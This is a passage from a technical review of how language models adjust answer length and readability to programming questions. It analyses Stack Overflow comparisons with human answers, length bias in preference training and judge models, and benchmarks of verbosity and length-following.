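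Even at 2.5%, only about 25 of the 1,000 answers counted as human would be AI-written. If those 25 tracked the questions as well as the best chat models' answers do, they would raise the human correlation by less than 0.01. AI-written answers therefore have little effect on that correlation, unless both estimates are far too low.

Gobara and colleagues also note that models released after they collected the posts may have been trained on those posts. Such a model might reproduce a human answer it had memorised instead of adjusting to the question.

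### Other reasons why question and answer scores agree

The scores of a question and its answer can agree just because the two share a subject, even if nobody adjusts to the asker. This applies to human answers too.

One post in the dataset concerns QuickCheck, a tool that tests programs written in the language Haskell on random inputs. The asker generated 10,000 random integers and wants to know why none is above 30. The human answer briefly explains that QuickCheck starts with small inputs and that a size setting controls them. GPT-4 gives the same explanation at greater length, step by step. Gobara and colleagues judge the question and both answers to be similarly difficult. However, any good answer would have to discuss QuickCheck, its generator and the size setting, whether the asker was a student or a professor.

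A text's subject continues to affect its readability even when a model is deliberately making the text easier or harder to read. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4* (2024), a version of GPT-4 successfully did both when told to, but the readability of the new versions still correlated with that of the originals.

Sharing words with the question may also help models more than people. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms* (2024) cites work by Guo and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's answers stick closely to the question while human answers often stray from it. An answer that stays on topic will tend to reuse more of the question's words.

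Shared words may explain some of the correlation between the difficulty of questions and answers. For people and for every instruction-tuned model, the correlation is higher on Reading Ease than on Flesch-Kincaid, and Reading Ease gives word length almost three times as much weight relative to sentence length. This would happen if long words that appear in both question and answer produced much of the correlation, but also if the sentence counts were unreliable, as they probably are in texts full of code.

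Removing the HTML tags left the code in the text, with nothing to mark where it begins and ends. Code can therefore raise an answer's Flesch-Kincaid grade even if the explanation stays the same. For example, an answer with 100 words in six sentences and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 8.6. If it also includes code that the program counts as 60 more words with no full stop, the average sentence grows from 16.7 to 26.7 words and the grade rises to 12.5, assuming the same syllables per word. Questions that contain code probably tend to receive answers that contain code, which would push both scores up and raise the correlation. Code can also lower the correlation by adding noise, for instance when the program counts the dots in file names as full stops. Both effects apply to people and models, though not necessarily equally, because they may include different amounts of code.

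Restating the question can also raise the correlation. In the QuickCheck example, GPT-4 writes "The reason you're seeing a maximum value of 30", which repeats the asker's observation before explaining it. A program that returned the question unchanged would have a rank correlation of 1 and a mean gap of 0. People also quote the question or copy its code, but if they do so less often than chat models, the comparison unfairly favors the models. A base model can also raise its correlation by continuing the question in the asker's style instead of answering it.

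Much of the base models' output is unusable as an answer. Llama 2 13B's output has an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 49, far above any school grade, which suggests unbroken strings and very long sentences. Gobara and colleagues skipped blank and similarly unsuitable outputs, but at most 16 of the 1,000 for any model.

As a rough calculation, suppose that some of Llama 2 7B's outputs score at random and the rest track the questions as well as Llama-2-chat's do. The correlation then falls roughly in proportion to the share of random outputs, so a drop from 0.538 to 0.157 requires about 70% of them to be random. That share is large but not impossible for a model whose outputs are on average three times as long as those of its chat version. The human answers do not have this problem. It makes base models look worse compared with both people and tuned models, and it inflates the apparent effect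 of instruction tuning on difficulty tracking.

### A control for shared topics

As a simple check using the existing answers, researchers could pair each question with the answer to a different question on the same topic, such as another one about Haskell testing tools, and recalculate the correlation. The writer of that answer never saw the question it is paired with, so any remaining correlation must come from the topic or from the usual style of people who discuss it. Only the amount by which the original correlation exceeds this one could reflect adjustment to the question. Running the check separately for people and for each model would also show whose scores depend most on the topic. Matching by broad topic would miss some of the topic's effect, though, because two questions about Haskell may still need different technical terms.

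A stronger test would vary the wording of a question while keeping the problem the same. *RephQA* (2025) comes close to this. It tested whether models can infer the right reading level from a public health question alone, using three variants of each question that need different amounts of medical knowledge. Because the required knowledge changes, the content of a good answer changes too. To isolate wording, the test would need easy, medium and hard versions of each programming question, all with the same code, technical terms and problem.

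The analysis would then compare answers within each problem. If Q is the difficulty of one version of a question and A the difficulty of its answer, the adjustment is the slope

b = Σ (Q − mean Q for that problem) × (A − mean A for that problem) ÷ Σ (Q − mean Q for that problem)²

where the sums run over all versions of all problems. Subtracting each problem's averages removes whatever its topic adds to every version.

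Suppose the three versions of a question are at grades 6, 9 and 12. A model that answers at grades 9.0, 9.1 and 8.9 has a slope of about 0. A model that answers at grades 8, 9 and 10 has a slope of 0.33, so its answers rise one grade for every three-grade rise in the question. Across many different problems, both models could still show a strong ordinary correlation between question and answer difficulty, because harder topics would raise both.

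A positive slope could still come from copying, since a model may repeat longer words from the hard version of the question. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove restated sentences and score only words that appear in no version of the question. Human experts could answer the same questions for comparison, as long as each expert saw only one version of each question.

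## Answer length on Stack Overflow questions

How well a model fits its answer length to the question depends on both its average answer length and whether it gives longer answers to longer questions. A model that always writes 300 words may match the human average without adjusting to the question, while another may adjust but still write five times too much.

Gobara and colleagues measured length in characters, with any code included. The table shows some of their results under the plain prompt.

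| Answers from | Mean characters | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,729 (doubtful) | 0.203 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,745 | 0.047 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 1,895 | 0.306 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3,995 | −0.070 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 1,965 | 0.402 |
| Mistral 7B | 5,014 | 0.042 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 1,902 | 0.375 |
| Code Llama 7B | 5,980 | 0.016 |
| Code Llama-Instruct 7B | 5,778 | −0.018 |
| OpenChat 7B | 5,747 | −0.092 |
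| Starling 7B | 6,941 | −0.110 |
| Orca 2 13B | 1,213 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,324 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 2,328 | 0.268 |

Llama-2-chat 7B's answers are a third as long as its base model's, and Mistral-Instruct's are less than 40% as long as Mistral's. Instruction tuning changes Code Llama's average answer length by less than 7% at every model size. GPT-4's answers became three quarters longer between June and November 2023.

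### How long are the human answers?

The figure of 1,729 characters for human answers is inconsistent with the token counts in the same paper. Human answers average 338 tokens, which would mean 5.1 characters per token. The Llama 2 tokenizer used for these counts usually gives about four characters per token in English prose and fewer in code. The questions average about 552 tokens with their titles, so 1,729 characters would be a more typical 3.1 per token. The row labelled "Human" may therefore describe the questions rather than the answers.

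The mean gaps in length provide a partial check, because the average gap between question and answer cannot be smaller than the difference between their average lengths. Under the "complex" prompt, Starling's answers average 8,061 characters with a mean gap of 6,512, so the questions must average at least 1,549 characters. Under the plain prompt, Orca 2 13B's answers average 1,213 characters with a mean gap of 948, so the questions can average at most 2,161. The doubtful figure lies inside this range, but that does not prove it is the questions' average, since the human answers could have a similar one.

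The discrepancy is unresolved, and it affects the conclusion about whether chat models write more or less than people. If the human answers also have 3.1 characters per token, they average about 1,050 characters.

| Answers from | Mean characters | If people average 1,729 | If people average 1,050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 7B | 1,164 | 33% shorter | 11% longer |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,324 | 23% shorter | 26% longer |
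| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 1,392 | 19% shorter | 33% longer |
| Vicuna 13B | 1,593 | 8% shorter | 52% longer |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 1,895 | 10% longer | 80% longer |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 2,328 | 35% longer | 122% longer |

With the lower figure, all 25 models write more than people. The true figure could also lie in between. If the answers contain more prose than the questions, they might have four characters per token and average about 1,350 characters, almost the same as the average for the June version of GPT-4.

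The human length correlation does not depend on this average, because it comes from comparing each question with its own answer. But if the row describes the questions, so do its average readability scores.

The mean gap in length between question and answer is 1,244 characters for people, 934 for Llama-2-chat 70B and 891 for Vicuna. These figures are hard to interpret because there is no reason an answer should be as long as its question. The models' gaps are smaller partly because the models write about as much as the average asker. If people's answers average 1,050 characters and the questions 1,729, at least 679 characters of the human gap come from people writing less than the askers.

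### How over-generation happens

At each step, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, including the stop token. After a complete answer, a chat model usually makes the stop token by far the most likely, while a base model may give more probability to text that often follows an answer on a web page, such as a comment or the heading of a new question. If the base model writes the heading, it is most likely to continue with a question, then an answer, and so on up to the limit of 3,072 tokens.

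*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a base model that often answered short reasoning problems correctly, then continued with irrelevant text that looked like part of a web document. The paper traces this to the model's training, which included stop tokens in the text but never scored the model on predicting them.

*When to Stop?* (2024) found that every code model it tested produced excess text, though supervised fine-tuning reduced it. The models completed the function the researchers wanted, then added further functions or test code. In one example, a model repeated the same kind of comment until it reached the length limit.

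Base models can also write too little. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for a creative solution for Clara, an overworked student. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B only added a sentence asking how Clara could decide what to do. Programming prompts that ended with the marker for closing a block of code often produced no output, probably because the model treated the marker as the end of the document. Gobara and colleagues report both over-generation and under-generation in base Llama 2, so its average length combines outputs that are far too long with some that are far too short.

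The averages give a rough idea of how many outputs ran to the limit. At 3.1 characters per token, an output of 3,072 tokens has about 9,500 characters. Suppose that each Llama 2 7B output either reaches this length or stops where its chat version would, at 1,895 characters on average. If s is the share of outputs that reach the limit, then

1,895 + s × (9,500 − 1,895) = 5,745

and s is 0.51, or about half. The same calculation gives two thirds for Starling. If many of the other outputs are short fragments, the share at the limit must be higher.

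The average length of a base model's output is therefore a poor measure of how much it writes in answer to a question. Gobara and colleagues infer from the shorter outputs of tuned models that instruction tuning probably helps models regulate length. The averages support only the narrower conclusion that tuning teaches most of these models to stop. Cutting each base output at the end of its first answer, as in the test suggested for difficulty, would show whether tuning also changes the length of the answer itself.

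### Do longer questions get longer answers?

Gobara and colleagues describe the length correlations as consistently low for all models. This is fair, since none is above 0.47 under the plain prompt, but it leaves out a clear difference between models and people. Of the 13 general chat models, 11 have a higher length correlation than people, whose correlation is 0.203. With 1,000 questions, a model needs about 0.29 to be clearly ahead, by the same method as for difficulty. Nine models are above that level, including all three Llama-2-chat models, at 0.306 to 0.402. The November version of GPT-4 and Orca 2 7B are ahead by margins that could be due to chance, and OpenChat and Starling are behind.

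The correlations range from −0.113 to 0.119 for the base models and from −0.143 to 0.102 for the Code Llama-Instruct models. Tuning improves difficulty tracking in all eight pairs of base and tuned models, but clearly improves length tracking only in the Llama 2 and Mistral pairs.

Over-generation could produce much of this pattern. Outputs that run to the limit are all about equally long, whatever the question, and longer than all the others. If they occur at random and make up a share s of the outputs, they reduce a rank correlation to about (1 − s)² times its original value. If half of the outputs ran to the limit, Llama-2-chat 7B's correlation of 0.306 would fall to about 0.08. Base Llama 2 7B's correlation is 0.047, and the difference is within the margin of error. So the length of the base model's answers might follow question length as well as the chat model's does, up to the point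 where the answers should have ended.

The same estimate works less well for Llama 2 70B. The average length of its outputs suggests that about a quarter of them reached the limit, which would leave a correlation of about 0.2 instead of the reported −0.070. Its outputs are also the least similar in meaning to the human answers, so many may be fragments or unrelated text.

The negative correlations look odd, since few people would deliberately write less in reply to a longer question, and they may be a side effect of the limit. Longer questions probably contain more code, and their answers may too. Code has fewer characters per token, so an output of 3,072 tokens contains fewer characters if it is mostly code. The software could also be responsible, because one common way of setting a limit in the Hugging Face library, used in the study, counts the question and the output together, leaving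 less room after a long question. The paper describes the limit as one on output but does not name the setting. Either explanation would fit Code Llama-Instruct 70B, which under the "simple" prompt has both the longest outputs of all the models, at 8,289 characters, and the lowest length correlation, at −0.379.

Even a high correlation for a chat model may reflect very little adjustment. A model that wrote 300 words for the shortest question and 320 for the longest, with the rest in order between them, would have a correlation of 1. Human answers vary much more. One person may reply to a long post with a single corrected line while another replies to a short one with a tutorial, which lowers the human correlation even when both replies suit the asker.

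Prompting also affects length tracking and difficulty tracking differently. Asking the June version of GPT-4 for complex language weakened its difficulty tracking but raised its length correlation from 0.370 to 0.513. Asking for simple language had the same two effects to a lesser degree, even though it shortened the answers by a quarter and asking for complex language lengthened them by about a fifth. If both correlations came from a single ability to judge what the asker needs, they would be unlikely to move in opposite directions. To a model, the length of a question may mainly indicate how much material there is to deal with, such as how many errors or lines of code.

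### Why some tuned models also run on

OpenChat, Starling and most of the Code Llama-Instruct models write about as much as base models. One possible cause is that the prompts lacked the chat format's tokens. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) explains that these tokens normally separate the request from the response.

OpenChat's results fit this hypothesis. Its answers average 5,747 characters under the plain prompt, 3,932 under the "simple" one and 3,517 under the "complex" one. Its length correlation rises from −0.092 under the plain prompt to 0.130 and 0.191 under the other two. The sentence added to those two prompts asks for a response, which may partly make up for the missing format. Code Llama-Instruct 34B also writes less with either instruction, and its correlation rises from 0.102 to about 0.27.

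The missing chat format explains other results less well. Starling's answers get longer with the instructions, reaching 8,061 characters under the "complex" prompt. When asked for a teacher's next turn in an English lesson, Starling wrote 5,100 characters on average, compared with 532 from OpenChat and fewer than 400 from every other model. Llama-2-chat, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were also trained with a chat format, yet they usually stopped without it. If the missing format is the cause, some models must depend on it much more than others.

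The software could also have failed to recognise the end of an answer. Some chat models end a turn with their own special token instead of the general end-of-text token. A program that waits for the general token will let such a model keep writing after its answer is finished. Rerunning the experiment with each model's own chat format and end-of-turn token would test both explanations. Until someone does, the long outputs of these models are weak evidence that training on code or on preferences makes a model worse at controlling length.

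### Comparisons with accepted answers

Two other studies compared models' answers with accepted answers, which askers mark as having solved their problem. In *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT 624 questions about Python and Java from 2022, each with more than five upvotes. They used a system prompt that described the model as a question-and-answer chatbot for programmers.

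| | Mean words, accepted answer | Mean words, ChatGPT | Questions where ChatGPT wrote more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 323 | 172 | 235 of 442 |
| Java | 314 | 173 | 89 of 182 |

The accepted answers are nearly twice as long as ChatGPT's on average, but ChatGPT wrote the longer answer to about half of the questions. A minority of very long human answers must account for the difference in averages, so the averages don't predict which answer to a particular question will be longer.

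These averages do not settle the doubt about the human figure in the Stack Overflow experiment, because accepted answers to popular questions are probably fuller than the newest answers on the site, which Gobara and colleagues used. An answer with fewer words can also still be verbose. In another 2023 comparison, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers to be verbose.

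*An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms* also examined whether longer questions get longer answers. It covers 2,564 Python and JavaScript questions from 2022, with answers from text-davinci-003, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. Not counting common words such as "the", accepted answers averaged 376 words for JavaScript and 340 for Python, compared with 139 and 116 for the model's answers.

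People matched the length of their answers to the question more closely than the model did here, the reverse of the result for most chat models in the Stack Overflow experiment. The correlation between question and answer was 0.24 for people and 0.14 for the model in word count, and 0.34 and 0.09 in amount of code. These are Pearson correlations, which use actual lengths rather than ranks, so a few very long posts can affect them strongly. The amount of code in the question linearly explains about 12% of the variation in the amount of code in people's answers, and less than 1% in the model's.

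The researchers' selection of answers probably widened the gap in code. They kept only questions whose accepted answer contained code, but the model's answer contained code for 1,575 of the 2,564 questions. An answer without code has a code length of zero, however much code the asker posted. The researchers also dropped model answers of fewer than 20 words, which removed a third of the questions. They varied the model's maximum answer length with the length of the question, but this probably mattered little because most of the model's answers were far below the maximum.

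The human correlation for code may arise because people often repost the asker's whole program with the fix included. Changing one line of a 60-line program then produces a 60-line answer. Answer length would therefore follow question length without any judgement of what the asker knows. The model more often explained the fix in words, which may suit an expert but leave a beginner unsure where to put the change.

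### Newer models

Models from 2026 still pad their answers to Stack Overflow questions more than people do. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 on 363 questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. Engineers who could see which answers came from a model judged 69.1% of the models' answers to be verbose, compared with 5.8% of the accepted Stack Overflow answers.

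The study also split each model answer into the parts that answer the question and the surrounding text, such as background and summaries. All four models gave 23% to 43% less surrounding text on conceptual questions than on debugging questions. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.5 separate solutions or explanations per question, and Gemini 3.1 gave 3.2. Debugging questions get longer answers and also tend to be long themselves, because askers paste in their code, so question type alone could create a correlation between question and answer length. Hu and colleagues do not report whether question and answer length are correlated, and they tested no base models, so their study updates the evidence on average answer length but not on whether answer length tracks question length.

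Whether models write more than people also depends on the human text used for comparison. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared answers from chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-2-chat 13B, with the reference answers in several general question sets, and found that the models usually wrote substantially more. Accepted answers on Stack Overflow often contain whole programs and are much longer than the reference answers in such datasets.

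On larger programming tasks, current models' answers can be far longer than any in the 2023 comparisons. In *RepoEviAgent* (2026), five models answered questions about whole code repositories, and each model's answers averaged between 1,260 and 2,553 words. Longer answers were not reliably better. GLM-5.3 passed 76% of the tasks with about 1,470 words per answer, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 1.7 times as much and passed 52%. The shortest answers, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the lowest pass rate, at 25%.

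Tuned models also still occasionally fail to stop. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a reply from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 to an input that looked like corrupted text. The model wrote early on that the right response was to ask what the user meant, then generated another 19,498 tokens of speculation about the text before reaching the limit. A few replies like this among 1,000 would noticeably raise a model's average length, so studies of newer models should report the median length and the share of outputs that reach the limit.

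## What training does to answer length, and how long current answers are

To get the length of an answer right, a model needs three separate abilities: stopping when the answer is complete, keeping to a length the user states, and choosing a suitable length when the user states none. People rarely state a length when they ask about something like a Python error, so fitting an answer to the asker depends mostly on the third ability.

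Instruction tuning mainly improves stopping. Preference training can then make answers longer again, because raters and judge models often prefer long answers.

### Learning to stop

Training on example responses removes most, but not always all, of the over-generation found in base models. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from the French developer Mistral, describes a three-billion-parameter reasoning model that was verbose and repetitive after this training and sometimes never stopped generating text. Mistral reduced the problem by also training the model to match the token probabilities of another Mistral model, Magistral Small.

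Mistral's preference training also targets endless answers. The model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them, but any response caught in a loop automatically loses. Because the current model writes the responses, the comparisons include the loops it falls into, whereas comparisons prepared in advance might contain none. Preference training can therefore shorten answers as well as lengthen them, depending on which responses win.

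### How preference training makes answers longer

Developers usually fit the reward model to the judges' choices between two responses, A and B, by assuming that

probability that A beats B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward model's score for a response. If longer responses win slightly more often, the reward model can predict the choices better by giving long responses higher scores. Writing more is then an easy way for the chat model to earn a high score.

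Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked answer length through this whole process. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 7B and trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning method for preferences. They ran the experiment on three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange sites, with upvotes as the preferences. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both good responses and deliberately unhelpful ones.

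| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

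A slight preference for length can have a large effect because training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. In theory, the best possible model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

If the WebGPT reward depended only on which of two responses was longer, a 55.7% win rate for the longer one would correspond to a reward difference of ln(0.557 ÷ 0.443), or 0.23. With β at 0.04, the value in these experiments, the optimal model's odds of writing the longer response would be about 300 times the starting odds. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a 56% preference for longer responses can make a model much more likely to write them.

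Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting responses into 20-token bands and comparing the rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer responses. The 53% figure for Stack is harder to interpret because the starting model's responses were already close to the output limit.

They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at length:

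reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

Models trained on this length formula beat their starting versions about as often as models trained on the learned reward did. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may rate long responses higher, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while training on the length formula gave 118 tokens and 56%, so the training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the model has to use more descriptive text to make its responses longer.

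Raising β and penalizing length directly both reduced the growth in response length, but whenever training succeeded, the responses were still longer than at the start.

Changing the data worked better on Stack. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The resulting model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and the judges preferred it to the standard PPO model 57% of the time. Upvotes on technical answers therefore contain information about quality apart from length. But on WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance, and on RLCD its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

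### Length growth without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO also makes responses longer. In their dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In their data on summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of about 8%. Despite these small differences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote responses about twice as long on average after DPO.

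DPO increases the following margin, where A is the preferred response, B the rejected one, p the probability that the trained model gives to a response and p₀ the probability that the starting model gave to it:

margin = β × ln(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − β × ln(p(B) ÷ p₀(B))

Park and colleagues add α × (length of A − length of B) to the margin. This term increases the margin when the preferred response is longer, so those comparisons change the model less, while comparisons in which the preferred response is shorter change it more. At the same average length, the corrected models had higher win rates than ordinary DPO models, by nearly 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries, as judged by GPT-4. A different correction, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), shortened responses by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

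### Judges that favour long answers

Length bias also affects the tests developers use to choose between models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer from the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, but 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

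They corrected for this by predicting each judgement from three terms:

probability of winning = logistic(model quality + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + difficulty of the instruction)

The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. By this estimate, the concise version wins 41.9% of the time and the detailed version 51.6%.

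On these 805 instructions, the November version of GPT-4 wrote 80% more than the June version, much as it did in the Stack Overflow experiment. The correction raises the June version's win rate against it from 15.8% to 30.2%, so length accounts for a large part of the November version's apparent lead.

Correcting for length brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to one based on votes by human users, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But because the correction treats length purely as a bias, it also removes some of the credit a longer answer earns by explaining something the user needed.

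Newer judge models differ in whether they prefer longer responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of responses in which one was the other padded with filler. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer response, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12.

Some newer reward models lean towards concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score a correct solution to a school maths problem higher than an incorrect one. An older model did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One, from the Allen Institute for AI, was right 81% of the time with concise correct solutions and 56% with verbose ones. Training a chat model on rewards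 from these newer models could make its answers too short for someone who needs every step.

A penalty on length can also cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted reward for every token. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

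They argue that reward models respond to several superficial features at once, so when training penalizes one, it relies more on the others. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

Another approach is to use a reward that extra text does not automatically raise. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has a model guess the instruction from the response alone, then scores the response by how closely the guess matches the real instruction. Padding that strays from the topic makes the guess worse. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved results on several benchmarks without making responses longer. But the reward measures whether a response fits the instruction, so an answer written for a beginner and one written for an expert could both score well.

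### Obeying a stated length

When a user does state a length, the model has to plan and count, which early chat models did poorly. *InstructCMP* (Do, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) asked Llama-2-chat 13B to shorten news sentences by deleting the less important words. The reference versions kept 45% of each sentence.

Without a stated length, the model kept about 30 percentage points more of the sentence than the reference did. A second prompt, which stated how many words to delete and told the model to reason step by step, did not help, and the error was 32 points. A third prompt, which the researchers call length priming, stated how many words the sentence had, how many to keep and how many to delete. It reduced the error to 10 points, perhaps because the model had less counting to do.

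Do and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples. With length priming, the error on the news sentences almost disappeared. Without a stated length, it was also small, at −1.3 points. But on a second set of sentences, whose references kept 72% of the words, the same model fell 24 points below the reference because it had learned to cut as much as a typical training sentence needed, whatever the sentence. Stating the length reduced this error to 4 points. Chat models may learn a default answer length from their training examples in the same way.

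Later models are better at meeting a requested length. *BeLLMan* (2025) had several models summarise 100 research papers at requested lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Within each family, larger models generally came closer to the target, and GPT-4o came closest overall. Adding the word "exactly" to the request made Google's Gemma 3 27B noticeably more accurate.

*LIFEBench* (2025) reports that many models could follow moderate length limits, but most struggled with very short and very long ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reached the longest target, 8,192 words. The benchmark combines 360 tasks, including questions from Stack Exchange, with ten target lengths and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most and at least), according to *Length Value Model* (2026).

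A length limit can also lower the score of a very capable model. In *MA-Bench* (2026), models write planning briefs of at most 3,000 words, and a judge model scores the content. Without the limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much, and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.370 to 0.493. The extra text therefore contained some relevant material, but Astra's readers would have three times as much to read for a score only 16% higher. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reader, and the score doesn't measure it because the judge considers only content.

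### Default length when a short answer is enough

Developers influence default length through the examples they choose as well as through preferences. Mistral added long reasoning traces to the examples for its ordinary chat models. These improved results in science and mathematics, but they also led to long stretches of second-guessing in the models' answers, which *Ministral 3* calls "undesirable and unnatural for a general-purpose chat model".

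To measure how much unrequested text models write, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench. It consists of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Each prompt has a minimal answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear, and the score counts the characters beyond it:

YapScore = max(0, characters in the response − characters in the minimal answer)

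A model's result in each category is its median score, and its overall result, the YapIndex, is the average of the three medians. The benchmark uses no system prompt, ignores formatting symbols and separate reasoning traces, and does not check whether answers are correct. The table gives the middle value and range of the medians across all 76 leaderboard entries, which include some models both with reasoning on and with it off.

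| Category | Prompts | Example and minimal answer | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or unclear input | 60 | A row of smileys: "Could you clarify your question?" | 190 | 18 to 1,200 |
| Single facts | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?": "George Orwell" | 127 | 8.5 to 1,126 |
| One-line code | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc": `wc -l file.txt` | 461 | 1.5 to 2,096 |

A score of around 40 for a single fact is not a concern, since even the one-sentence answer "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than the minimal answer, "Jupiter". More than a quarter of the models have medians below 60 in this category, so they typically reply with about one sentence. The middle value of 127 allows for another sentence or two. At the other extreme, DeepSeek V3.2 answered "Who discovered penicillin?" with a history of the drug from the contaminated dish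 to the Nobel Prize.

Requests for code produce the most excess text, which is relevant to the Stack Overflow results. Asked for the Git command that displays a project's state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the command with an explanation of its output, a sample of that output and several variants. These additions might please a beginner but not an expert who had forgotten the command. YapBench counts everything after the command as excess whoever is asking, because each prompt has only one minimal answer.

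More capable models do not have to add extra text. GPT-5.2 has a median of 21 excess characters on the code prompts, compared with 616 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Some models do well in one category and badly in another. GPT-5 has the lowest result for single facts, at 8.5, but its result for unclear input is 272.5, because it tends to offer material instead of asking what the user meant.

Borisov and colleagues also found a weak upward trend in the YapIndex by release date across 57 models, with a correlation of 0.21. The 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. Release date explains about 4% of the variation between models.

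Individual developers' YapIndex scores have not risen steadily. OpenAI's rose from 23 for GPT-3.5 to 51 for GPT-4 and 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167 for GPT-4o, 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 200 in version 3.5 to 285 in version 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97. Developers' training decisions seem to matter more than when a model was released.

YapBench has no prompts that call for a long answer, though Borisov and colleagues plan to add some. Until then, a model that answered everything in five words would score very well. The benchmark can show that a model writes too much for simple requests, but not whether it adjusts length to the request.

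### Comparisons with legal experts

Two benchmarks from October 2026 compare models with legal experts on harder questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 737 questions requiring written answers. Average answer length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt for most questions asked for a concise answer, so these averages are not a good guide to the models' default lengths.

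The benchmark better shows how the answers change with the question. Its 682 shorter questions have three levels of complexity, from naming the competent authority to resolving a conflict between laws. Manrique and colleagues scored the answers with the Fernández-Huerta index, a reading-ease formula for Spanish in which higher scores mean easier text.

| Complexity of the question | Experts' answers | Models' answers |
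|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.5 | 42.8 |
| High | 37.7 | 37.4 |

Models and experts write at almost the same level on the most complex questions, but experts write much more plainly on the simplest ones. From low to high complexity, the experts' scores fall by 14.8 points and the models' by 5.4, so the models vary their wording just over a third as much as the experts do.

This is compatible with the higher rank correlations of several chat models in the Stack Overflow experiment, because rank correlations don't measure how far the scores move. That experiment also measured how the questions were worded, not how complex the problems were.

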